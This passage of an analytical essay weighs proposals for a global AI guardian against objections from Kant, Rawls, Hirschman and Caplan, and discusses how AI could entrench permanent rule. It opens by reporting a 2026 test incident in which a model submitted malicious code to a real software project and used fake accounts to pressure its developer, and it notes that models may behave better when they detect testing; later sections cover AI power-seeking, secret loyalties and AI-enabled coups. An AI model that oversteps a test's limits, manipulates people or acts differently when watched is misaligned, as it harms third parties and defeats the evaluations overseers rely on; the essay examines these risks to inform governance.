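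A 2026 incident shows what misalignment can look like. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it.

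The institute said no harm resulted. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. But a guardian might have to run without those safeguards too, since stopping an attack could require breaking into the attacker's computers. In October the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So teaching an AI which actions are wrong isn't enough to make it avoid them.

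Newer models behaved better in the replays, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have helped, or the models may have realized that someone was testing them. The second possibility is a serious problem for Goertzel's sensible advice to get to know the Nanny before giving it much power. A trial shows how an AI behaves while people can still switch it off, but if the AI can tell when they can, the trial is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't.

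In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Both judgments can be right, because small failures that can be corrected in a chatbot could be disastrous in an AI that governs people.

Goertzel also dismissed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's warning that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. He thought it applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's argument is more general, because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The Nanny would have a particularly strong reason to seek power, because its instructions would include staying in control for up to 200 years.

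### How would it come to power?

Goertzel said that an AI Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone else.

The first route conflicts with premise 4, since governments too slow to build strong global institutions would probably be too slow to agree on an AI Nanny. The 2024 proposal has the same difficulty, because it requires an institution above national law before the guardian can start work. Turchin and colleagues think a united world government may have to come first and is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions.

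They suggest that governments might change their minds after a disaster, such as an AI-powered computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. But, as with the Panopticon, the most dangerous technologies might give no such warning.

Governments might conceivably accept an AI guardian even if they would refuse to be policed by one another's officials. A guardian whose code and goals all of them had approved could seem fairer than an agency staffed mostly by Americans, which Stalin expected the Baruch Plan to create. Governments would still have to agree on where to put its computers and who could repair them, and stop anyone from building a rival in the meantime. Stopping rivals could be very hard if Goertzel is right that advanced AI may soon run on networks of ordinary machines, because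 inspectors couldn't just watch a few large data centres.

Imposing the guardian avoids the need for agreement but could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an American AI stopped China from building its own, this could be an act of war under international law. Even the intention to build such a system might provoke a nuclear attack. They cite the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that creating a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear strike.

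In Bostrom's terms, the project would create a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivals would have a strong reason to attack first. Suppose a government believes that permanent subjection would be five times as bad as a war that would certainly stop the project. That government would do better to attack if it thinks the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. The developers could try to avoid this by working in secret, but then no outsider could check whether the guardian was safe.

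The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized a similar idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A pivotal act is a single decisive step in which one developer uses advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Critch argued that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out, because other groups have good reason to distrust a developer that intends to override them. He also rejected the assumption that one group must do the whole job, arguing that a developer could use its technology to help the outside world recognize the danger and leave enforcement to legitimate authorities.

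His criticism is strongest while there is time to persuade people. If a rival were about to release something lethal and no government would act, the developer would face a much harder choice. Bostrom also notes that trying to prevent a singleton can sometimes be harmful and risky, as can creating one by force. But the developer would have to be right about both the emergency and its own AI, with little chance to check either.

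An AI might also gain power without a war. Turchin and colleagues describe one so good at finding mutually beneficial agreements that every government wants its help. They also mention a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark in which an AI makes a fortune, then rigs elections and stages coups.

An AI that could gain power through skilled negotiation also poses a problem for the argument. Premise 4 is a prediction that states will fail to cooperate in time, based on the assumption that they will have roughly the help they have now. An AI capable of governing the world should also be very good at designing inspections and drafting treaties that rivals could accept. It might then help human institutions provide the protection themselves, without anyone needing to put it in charge.

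## Would a single world authority become a despotism with no exit?

Even if a global guardian prevented every catastrophe its makers feared, people would still have to live under it, with nowhere else to go. Philosophers raised this objection long before nuclear weapons and AI. The best-known version comes from Immanuel Kant, who considered in 1795 whether the world's states should merge to end war.

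### Kant's objection

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that independent states are in a state of war even when they aren't fighting, because each is always a threat to the others. They could end this by forming a federation or by submitting to one ruler. In the essay's *First Supplement*, he prefers a federation because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He thought a universal monarchy would produce a "soulless despotism" that stifled the seeds of good in people and then fell into anarchy.

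A despot can keep the peace for a while by making everyone weak, and Kant called the result "the burial ground of freedom". He hoped instead for peace among strong states that competed vigorously and kept each other in balance. He conceded that peoples with different languages and religions tend to hate each other and find pretexts for war, but he expected them to move gradually towards agreeing on principles.

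Kant calls a government despotic if the same person or body makes the laws and carries them out, because the ruler can then treat the public will as their own. An AI that decided which technologies to forbid and also enforced the ban would be despotic in this sense, however kind it was. Goertzel's AI Nanny partly avoids the problem, since programmers would write its goals and the AI would only pursue them. But once it was running, no legislature could amend those goals, and the Nanny would make the final decision about what they meant.

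### Did Kant reject every world state?

Elsewhere in the same essay, Kant is much more favourable to world government. He writes that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. But states refuse, so he settles for a voluntary league, which he calls a "negative surrogate" for a world republic.

The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant objected only to forcing states together. People without any government may force each other to accept one, because even a bad government gives them some law. But states already have laws, so if the strongest state compelled the others to join it, it could destroy rights that their citizens had won. It would also override those citizens' right to govern themselves, even if it meant well. On this reading, Kant still wanted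 a world federation with the power to enforce its laws, but he wanted states to enter it freely once they were ready.

Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), disagrees. Kant accepted that most states began in violence but didn't think this made them despotic forever. Fang concludes that Kant feared how a world state would govern, however it began. An ordinary state can reform itself gradually because its citizens discuss public affairs and its rulers have to compete with other states. A world state would have a less attentive public and no competitors, so it would be in greater danger of despotism even if every country had joined willingly.

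Kant's remark about laws losing force supports Fang's reading because it concerns size, not conquest. But Kleingeld better explains why Kant went on calling a world republic correct in theory. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's objection applies to a guardian that one state or company imposes on everyone else. On Fang's, it also applies to one that every country has approved.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's objection in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He says, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, that a world government would either be "a global despotism" or rule over "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife". Kant expected the despotism to turn into anarchy, whereas Rawls treats despotism and anarchy as alternatives. He seems to think that some regions would always want their independence, and that a world government would be either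 strong enough to suppress them or too weak to prevent civil war.

Rawls says little to support this, and Kleingeld complains that he uses Kant as a shortcut to avoid discussing a voluntary federation. Rawls's conclusion also applies only to a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He would let international organizations condemn human rights violations, impose economic sanctions and, in grave cases, intervene by force. He might therefore have accepted an agency that only inspected nuclear arsenals, but a guardian that policed every individual would be much closer to what he rejected.

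### What would AI change?

Kant's objection is that a government can't rule effectively over a great distance, and that a single ruler over everyone would deaden public life. AI could make the first claim false while leaving the second true.

Distance made large states hard to govern in Kant's time. Officials in Spanish America who disliked a royal order could reply with the formula "I obey but do not comply", and it might be a year before they heard from Madrid again. A larger state also needs more layers of officials, and each layer can misunderstand or resist its orders. Suppose each official supervises ten people, and each layer carries out 90 per cent of what the layer above wants. A state of ten million people needs seven layers, so about 48 per cent of the ruler's intentions reach the public. A world state of 8.2 billion needs ten layers, so about 35 per cent reach the public.

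Ordinary institutions have already solved much of this problem. India has more people today than the whole world had in 1795, and it holds national elections. AI could go much further, because copies of one system can apply the same rule to everyone with few or no officials in between. Surveillance would also take fewer people. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million, plus a larger number of informers. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million full-time employees. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could check one alarm per person per month with a tenth as many.

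Today's surveillance systems make too many mistakes for this job, but their error rate doesn't rise with a person's distance from the capital. If they become accurate enough, a world government no longer has to be a fragile empire, which leaves Rawls's other possibility, a global despotism.

Kant thought the same weakness that spoiled the laws would eventually bring the despotism down. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey, but a guardian with an AI police force, which Bostrom warned about, might not need them. How long such a guardian could last is a separate question, but its subjects couldn't count on it to collapse.

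People living under an oppressive guardian could not simply hope for it to collapse. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, its collapse would leave them with a devastating technology and nobody to police it. Anyone planning a rebellion, or deciding whether to join one, would have to consider this. The guardian could discourage its opponents by warning them of this danger, and the warning might well be true.

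AI does much less to weaken the claim that a world authority would be oppressive. Fang accepts that technology can help a government rule at a distance, but doubts that it can make people care about distant decisions. Rulers have strong reasons and plenty of resources to use new technology for control, while most individuals are more passive. Fang cites a review of research on municipalities, which found that people participate less in larger communities, partly because they feel they have less influence. AI translation could remove one obstacle to a worldwide debate, but each participant would still be one voice among 8.2 billion. However, hundreds of millions of people vote in India's elections, which suggests that many people can still participate in a very large community.

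In another essay, which Fang quotes, Kant called a paternalistic government "the greatest despotism thinkable" because its subjects, like children, must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy. Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would abolish disease and scarcity while keeping humanity away from dangerous inventions, comes close to this description. People might still prefer living under it to dying of a disease it could cure. Kant's objection is that they would lose the habit of governing themselves, which they would need if the Nanny made a serious mistake or gave up its power.

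He also thought that rivalry restrained despots. A state needs wealth to defend itself, and people don't create much wealth without some freedom, so a ruler who oppresses them too severely will fall behind rival states. A world state would have no rivals to restrain its ruler. But North Korea has had hostile neighbours and a ruinous economy for decades without becoming freer. Even in a world of separate states, rivalry may restrain rulers less if machines do most of the work, because rulers would then depend less on free and prosperous citizens. Military rivalry also gives rulers a reason to conscript people and build large armies, and Deudney expects a world without foreign enemies to avoid both.

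### What do people lose when they can't leave?

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a company, an organization or a country can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain. He applied the idea to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978).

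Being able to leave most obviously benefits the person who leaves. Hirschman quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of Brazil, whose families could join another band if their chief was too demanding or couldn't find enough food. The subjects of a large empire may have nowhere to go. The historian Edward Gibbon wrote in 1776 that for a Roman who had offended the emperor, "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman*). A world authority would be even harder to escape because, unlike Rome, it would have no frontier.

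Exit can also help people who stay. The French statesman Turgot hoped in 1778 that the chance to escape to America would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Montesquieu had earlier argued that rulers gained less by seizing property, and had to govern more wisely, once merchants could move their wealth abroad with bills of exchange, which promised payment elsewhere.

A simple model shows how this restraint works. Let h be the value of a person's life at home, a the value of the life they could have abroad, and c the cost of moving. The person leaves if

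h < a − c.

If life abroad is worth 80 on some scale and the burden of moving subtracts 30, a government can reduce the value of life at home to 50 before people want to leave. It can keep them from leaving by improving life at home or by making it harder to move, for example with a border fence. A world authority can also make life abroad worse, because it governs every place they might go.

The third benefit is that people can compare ways of living. East and West Germany began with the same language and much the same institutions, and most East Germans could see on West German television how people lived in the West. If a guardian banned a line of research everywhere, nobody could find out what had been lost by looking at a country without the ban. But a guardian exists to prevent experiments that could be fatal if a single country got them wrong. Losing the comparison is therefore easier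 to justify for a real black ball than for a technology that only looked like one, and comparison is one of the main ways to tell them apart.

Hirschman didn't think exit was always good. The rich can leave more easily than the poor, and they can block taxes and social reforms by threatening to move their money. Exit can also weaken voice by removing the people most likely to protest, which is why some authoritarian governments deport their critics. Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War that found a lower socialist vote where emigration was higher.

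Defenders of world government could reply that people with nowhere to go might work harder to improve the government they had. Hirschman saw something like this among the owners of capital in the largest capitalist countries, who felt there was no safer place for their money. They put more effort into influencing public policy and made concessions where reform was obviously necessary. But these were rich people in countries that let them speak. Without exit, people would have only voice to rely on, and a guardian that became oppressive would have a strong reason to suppress it.

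### East Germany

East Germany shows how a government can close the exits. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, left between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall, which raised c in the model. Hirschman compares the country with Ireland, where about 15 in every thousand residents emigrated each year in the late 1950s. The Irish government tried to raise h instead, with a 1958 plan to develop the economy and give people a reason to stay. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman isn't sure whether the plan succeeded or Britain's weaker economy had less work to offer.

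In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands reached West Germany within weeks. Protests grew in East German cities at the same time. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen, but nobody ordered them to shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

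Hirschman (1993) argues that emigration and protest together brought down the East German regime. For most of the country's history the two had been alternatives, because people who left couldn't protest. But in 1989 the departures exposed the government's weakness and encouraged protest among those who stayed. The speed of the collapse surprised many specialists, according to the publisher's summary of *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006).

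East Germany was an unusual case, since it had a much richer neighbour that spoke the same language and offered its people citizenship. The Soviet Union had also used troops against protesters in 1953 but declined to do so in 1989. So the case doesn't prove that exit usually topples dictators, but it does show how much the protesters' success depended on governments that East Germany didn't control. Under a single world authority, there would have been no Hungary to open its border and no West Germany to receive the refugees. If AI systems had controlled the police in Leipzig, the outcome would have depended on the systems' instructions, not on whether frightened officials were willing to order a massacre.

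### Do people have an exit now?

Defenders of world government can fairly object that the present world is less free than this suggests. Only about 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of humanity, live outside the country where they were born. Most people can't afford to emigrate, don't want to abandon their families or can't get permission to enter a better country. Since the 1990s, only about 34,000 North Koreans, out of a population of 26 million, have reached South Korea.

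A good world authority could give some of these people a better chance of leaving than they have today. It could forbid any government to lock its people in and compel other regions to accept refugees. For a North Korean, that might be worth much more than the theoretical independence of 193 states.

But separate states can also benefit people who never migrate. A few departures can persuade a government to treat everyone else better, as Turgot hoped. Other states can also rescue people who can't leave. Allied armies ended Nazi rule in 1945, and in 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. These governments mostly acted for their own reasons, and outsiders have left many other victims to die. Even so, a world authority would remove the possibility of outside rescue for everyone, including the majority who now live under tolerable governments.

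Internal exit is a more promising reply. A world authority could let self-governing regions make very different laws and guarantee everyone the right to move between regions, as citizens of the European Union can live in any of its 27 countries. This would preserve much of what Kant and Hirschman valued, because people could escape a bad regional government, regions would compete for residents, and everyone could compare the results of different laws.

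Internal exit wouldn't protect anyone from the world authority itself. If the authority makes life worse by the same amount in every region, h and a fall together and nobody gains by moving. Anyone the guardian lists as a suspect is listed in every region. Under universal monitoring, internal exit therefore remains as useful as before against regional rulers, but it is useless against whoever controls the monitoring.

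### Could a federation limit the guardian?

Few defenders of world government want the unified state that Rawls describes. The philosopher Attila Tanyi names Luis Cabrera and Torbjörn Tännsjö among those who think that only a world state can deal adequately with climate change, global injustice and the threat of nuclear war. Cabrera proposes gradual integration, somewhat like the European Union's, with democratic control at each stage. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that Kant's alternative has already been tried, because the United Nations and similar bodies rest on the consent of states and lack central enforcement, and that major wars still break out.

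Advocates of a world federation usually answer Kant by proposing to divide power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Pogge would give a world government final authority over some matters and states final authority over others. Alexander Wendt says a world state would have to control organized violence but could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and might not even need to abolish national armies.

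These designs could work reasonably well for a guardian that dealt only with nuclear weapons. Its inspectors would visit laboratories, mines and military bases. Each member state would keep its own courts, newspapers and police, and several could refuse to cooperate if the guardian exceeded its powers. The difficulty Craig raised would remain, since the guardian would have to be strong enough to disarm a great power, but it wouldn't need to know what ordinary people were doing.

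A guardian against home-made weapons couldn't leave its members so much independence, because even a small exempt country could harbour attackers. It couldn't let a member state leave, as Britain left the European Union, or shut down monitoring on its territory. The members could still make their own laws on taxes, schools, marriage and almost everything else. But they would lose the right to keep the guardian out, which they would need most if it became oppressive.

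As a compromise, each region could monitor its own people while the guardian audited the system without seeing the recordings, so that no single organization would watch all of humanity. But the guardian would need the power to take over from a region that failed to do its job, and it could abuse that power against a region that resisted it for good reasons. The guardian would also require every regional government, including the worst, to have a better surveillance system than the Stasi had. A guaranteed right to move between regions would be essential, and the guardian would have to enforce it against rulers who wanted to keep their people in.

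### Would a few prohibitions be enough?

The most modest proposal is a guardian that forbids only a few things, such as building a pathogen that could kill millions, and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom once imagined a discreet AI enforcer of this kind. This answers much of Kant's complaint about paternalism, because people would still decide for themselves how to live and make most of their own laws.

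Such a guardian might not keep to its original prohibitions, and even if it did, the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests that its subjects wouldn't be fully free. In his view, people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over their choices, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit applies the same idea to relations between states, and he counts invigilation, or keeping watch over others, as a way for one agent to dominate another. A guardian that watched everyone but rarely intervened would be like the kind master unless its subjects could hold it to rules that it couldn't change alone.

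A short list of prohibitions also doesn't reduce how much the guardian has to see. If people can make a weapon at home, the guardian has to look inside every home to enforce even one rule. Attackers could work anywhere that dissidents could meet in secret, so the guardian would have to watch those places too. The Leipzig marches grew out of weekly prayers for peace at the Church of St Nicholas, where people had been able to gather for years despite the Stasi. Software that looked only for weapons might never show such a meeting to an official. But the cameras would already be in the church, and whoever controlled the software could set it to look for something else.

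## Could a bad global order become permanent?

East Germany lasted 41 years, and its government fell for reasons that a single world authority might never face. If nothing could bring such an authority down, it would lead to lock-in, where nobody can change a regime or its values, perhaps for a very long time. This matters for premise 6, that the guardian would do less harm than it prevents, because a tyranny that lasts a thousand years does far more harm than one that lasts thirty.

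### How oppressive rule has ended

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders were the most common cause, removing 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

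A coup often just replaces one dictator with another, however. When a whole system of oppression ended or softened, several causes usually worked together.

| Cause | Example | Would an AI-run world order face it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader dies | Stalin in 1953, Mao in 1976 | No, software doesn't age |
| Soldiers and officials change sides | Romania in 1989 | No, if loyal machines do their work |
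| The economy declines | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | Yes, but it would have no rivals to fall behind |
| A foreign army wins | Germany in 1945 | No |
| People see better lives abroad | East Germany in 1989 | No |

A world government staffed by people would have no foreign rivals to invade it or show its subjects an alternative. But its leaders would still die and its soldiers could still desert, which might be enough to end it. China's Qin dynasty had conquered all its rival kingdoms by 221 BC but collapsed about 15 years later, soon after the first emperor died and his advisers tampered with the succession.

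### Caplan on totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the lack of an outside world would matter more than this suggests. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", from Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He focuses on totalitarian states, which try to remake human behaviour, rather than ordinary dictatorships, which have often been durable.

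Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Caplan therefore rejects the idea that Stalin's and Mao's systems ended because they didn't work.

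Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to travel and notice this. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because its officials would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

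Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make such a regime last much longer, since the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top, as Mikhail Gorbachev arguably did. Caplan therefore worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could exclude sceptics, and about drugs that could keep a dictator alive. An AI guardian would make such technologies unnecessary if its goals stayed fixed, because it would need no successor.

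His evidence comes from very few regimes, and he concedes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one data point. Anders Sandberg's analysis also suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. That fits Svolik's finding that most fallen dictators lost power to their colleagues. But the average includes many dictators who were weaker than Stalin or Mao.

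Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply at most a 20 per cent chance that the number will fall to one, since 25 per cent of 20 per cent is the full 5 per cent.

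Caplan calls these numbers guesswork. The 250-fold difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent also doesn't measure how much danger a world government would add, because a tyrant who conquered the world would reduce the number of countries to one too. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. That would be true only if a divided world is more likely to fall to a conqueror than a democratic world government is to decay into tyranny, and Caplan thinks conquest is very unlikely.

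A totalitarian guardian might also be bad at preventing catastrophes. Caplan notes that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI analysts wouldn't fear prison, but a ruler who punished unwelcome conclusions during training could have the same problem.

### How many people have governments killed?

The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number killed in battle. He called this "democide" and included massacres, deaths in labour camps and some famines. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mainly by adding China's famine of 1958 to 1962 and more deaths under colonial rule.

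Critics object to Rummel's method. He collected high and low estimates from published works and settled on figures in between, so exaggerated claims could raise his results even if no archive supported them. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia and found them far too high. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, while Caplan, using later work, gives 20 million. Caplan's figures are 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. His totals are disputed too, partly because scholars disagree about whether to count a famine caused by disastrous policy as killing. His total for China includes 30 million famine deaths.

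Replacing Rummel's Soviet figure with Caplan's would reduce the total from 169 million to about 127 million, still more than three times the battle deaths. The comparison shows that any estimate of a guardian's risks has to include mass killing by the guardian itself. It doesn't show whether people would have been safer with stronger governments and fewer wars, because battle deaths leave out civilians who died in wars, and governments committed many of the worst massacres during wars.

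Even 169 million is only about a seventh of the 1.23 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. But the worst governments have killed much larger shares of their own people. About a quarter of Cambodia's population died in roughly three years under the Khmer Rouge. If a world authority killed the same share of its population, about two billion people would die.

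A lasting regime wouldn't have to be so violent. Caplan thinks that totalitarian states needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and that drugs or genetic engineering might make people docile without terror. The death toll would then be a poor measure of what people had lost.

### How could AI preserve a regime?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed account in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument has three parts.

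The first is that a machine can store complicated goals without losing information. Under a written constitution, later generations have to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. A stored AI that had learned its founders' views in detail could answer such questions. Extra copies protect the stored data from errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies in many places also protects against earthquakes and fires.

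The second part is that AI systems could keep following the goals. They would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their values. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version of the AI for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies could learn the facts in different ways and then vote. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares restarting the original version to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

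The third part is that an institution with military and economic dominance could stop anyone from overthrowing it. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber its opponents, and it would need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. A global guardian would have to be able to stop people from building such weapons to do its job, and some proposals for an AI guardian would also let it stop them from creating a rival power. A guardian would therefore have much of the power needed to make a tyranny permanent.

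MacAskill adds that the public might not even want to rebel. If rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of children, most of the population might sincerely support the regime, which would then need little surveillance.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is feasible, but they don't claim it is likely. They are most confident about a regime that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could avoid many problems by halting progress. They are less sure that AI systems would reliably keep their values. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse could average no more than about one in 1.4 million per year. For a thousand years, the limit is about one in 1,400. The argument doesn't depend on a regime lasting a million years, since a thousand years of tyranny would be terrible enough.

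### How could such an order begin?

Rapid AI progress could produce a world government in two ways. The major powers might agree to form one because they feared new weapons or a race to build dangerous AI. Or one country or coalition might become so much stronger than everyone else that it governed the world in practice. Either government would have no competitors and could use AI to enforce its constitution, so the constitution could last for an extremely long time.

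A small lead could be enough if the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose two countries' economies both grow as e^(t²), where t is time, and one country is one unit of time ahead. Its economy is then e^(2t + 1) times as large as its rival's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 148 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, its economy would always be about 2.7 times as large.

Forethought expects something like this after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Caplan thought that modern communications would keep a country from monopolizing a breakthrough long enough to dominate the world. They disagree about how fast rivals can copy or rediscover each other's work. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, so they were evidently close together, which supports Caplan's view. But a lead of a few months would matter more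 if AI were compressing decades of progress into a few years.

A group within one country could also seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If a coup depends on 100 soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all cooperate is 13 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI do the same jobs, they will probably all obey or all refuse.

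Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. A leader could openly make the government's AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Developers could give an AI a secret loyalty that nobody else detects. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup or build weapons. Their recommendations include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest models. An AI guardian that prevented anyone else from having comparable AI would create exclusive access by design.

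*Thoughts on AGI and world government* tentatively concludes that a government should run the first AGI project if the project has a serious chance of becoming a world government. Company boards aren't designed to control political power. If a company's AI obeyed its chief executive, the executive could ignore the board and become a dictator in practice. A government project would at least start out subject to courts and elections, although those have often failed to stop a leader with a loyal army.

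The new rulers wouldn't need to secure permanent power all at once. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are safe for ten years use that time to make themselves safe for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. This works only if the risk of losing power shrinks from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, their chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and it keeps falling after that. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

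### Reasons to doubt permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson answers an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He points out that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied perfectly, but it "consistently rots", and old programs can be hard to run on new computers. Hanson also thinks MacAskill's scenario depends on one power suddenly pulling far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

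Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer. The institution they describe could restart its original AI and, if necessary, stop the technological changes that make software go out of date. But a regime that stops learning may also be less able to handle a surprise.

Complicated systems also fail in ways that backups don't prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The number of machines gave no protection, since they all ran the same software. Majority voting between copies has the same weakness, because it corrects independent errors but not a flaw that every copy shares.

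Nobody has yet built the technology discussed here. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Developers can't yet reliably give AI the goals they intend, as the behaviour of Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests showed. A dictator would have the same difficulty. If the dictator went ahead anyway, an AI with goals that nobody had chosen might end up in control, and this could be just as hard to undo.

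A divided world could still face lock-in even if Hanson's doubts about takeover are right. He accepts that competition could eventually make the values that win most often universal, whether or not they are good. MacAskill describes another way it could happen, if new technology makes territory permanently easier to defend than to conquer. Even the worst governments would then keep their territory, and no foreign army could rescue their subjects.

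MacAskill has therefore argued that the world may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition would probably lock in values much sooner than competition would. He offers this as a guess, and no such power has ever existed to test it against.

### What would make a guardian correctable?

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. The Roman Republic did this with its dictators, who received great power in an emergency for at most six months. Dictators obeyed this limit for about 300 years. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar ignored it, because they commanded armies loyal to them rather than to the republic. An expiry date would protect people from a guardian only if somebody else controlled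 enough force, or enough of the guardian's computers and electricity, to make it give up power.

A guardian could be stable in some respects and open to change in others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, it might enforce a permanent ban on engineered pathogens but let voters replace its leaders and change everything else it did. The votes would mean little if the guardian could decide who was allowed to campaign, or shape people's preferences before they voted. Several independent groups would also need to inspect its AI for secret loyalties and be able to stop it.

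In Caplan's account of the Soviet collapse, Gorbachev could change the system because it had let someone with doubts reach the top. A guardian that chose only reliable believers as officials, or restarted its original AI whenever a newer version disagreed, would remove the people and systems most likely to notice its mistakes.

These protections would also make a good guardian easier to remove. Suppose a guardian had to win a vote every ten years. A corrupt guardian that could manipulate its way to a 90 per cent chance of winning each time would have about an even chance of losing power within 70 years. But a good guardian with a 95 per cent chance of winning each vote would have a 40 per cent chance of losing power within a century, perhaps while the weapons it was guarding against still existed.

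## Would a mandate to prevent catastrophe stay limited?

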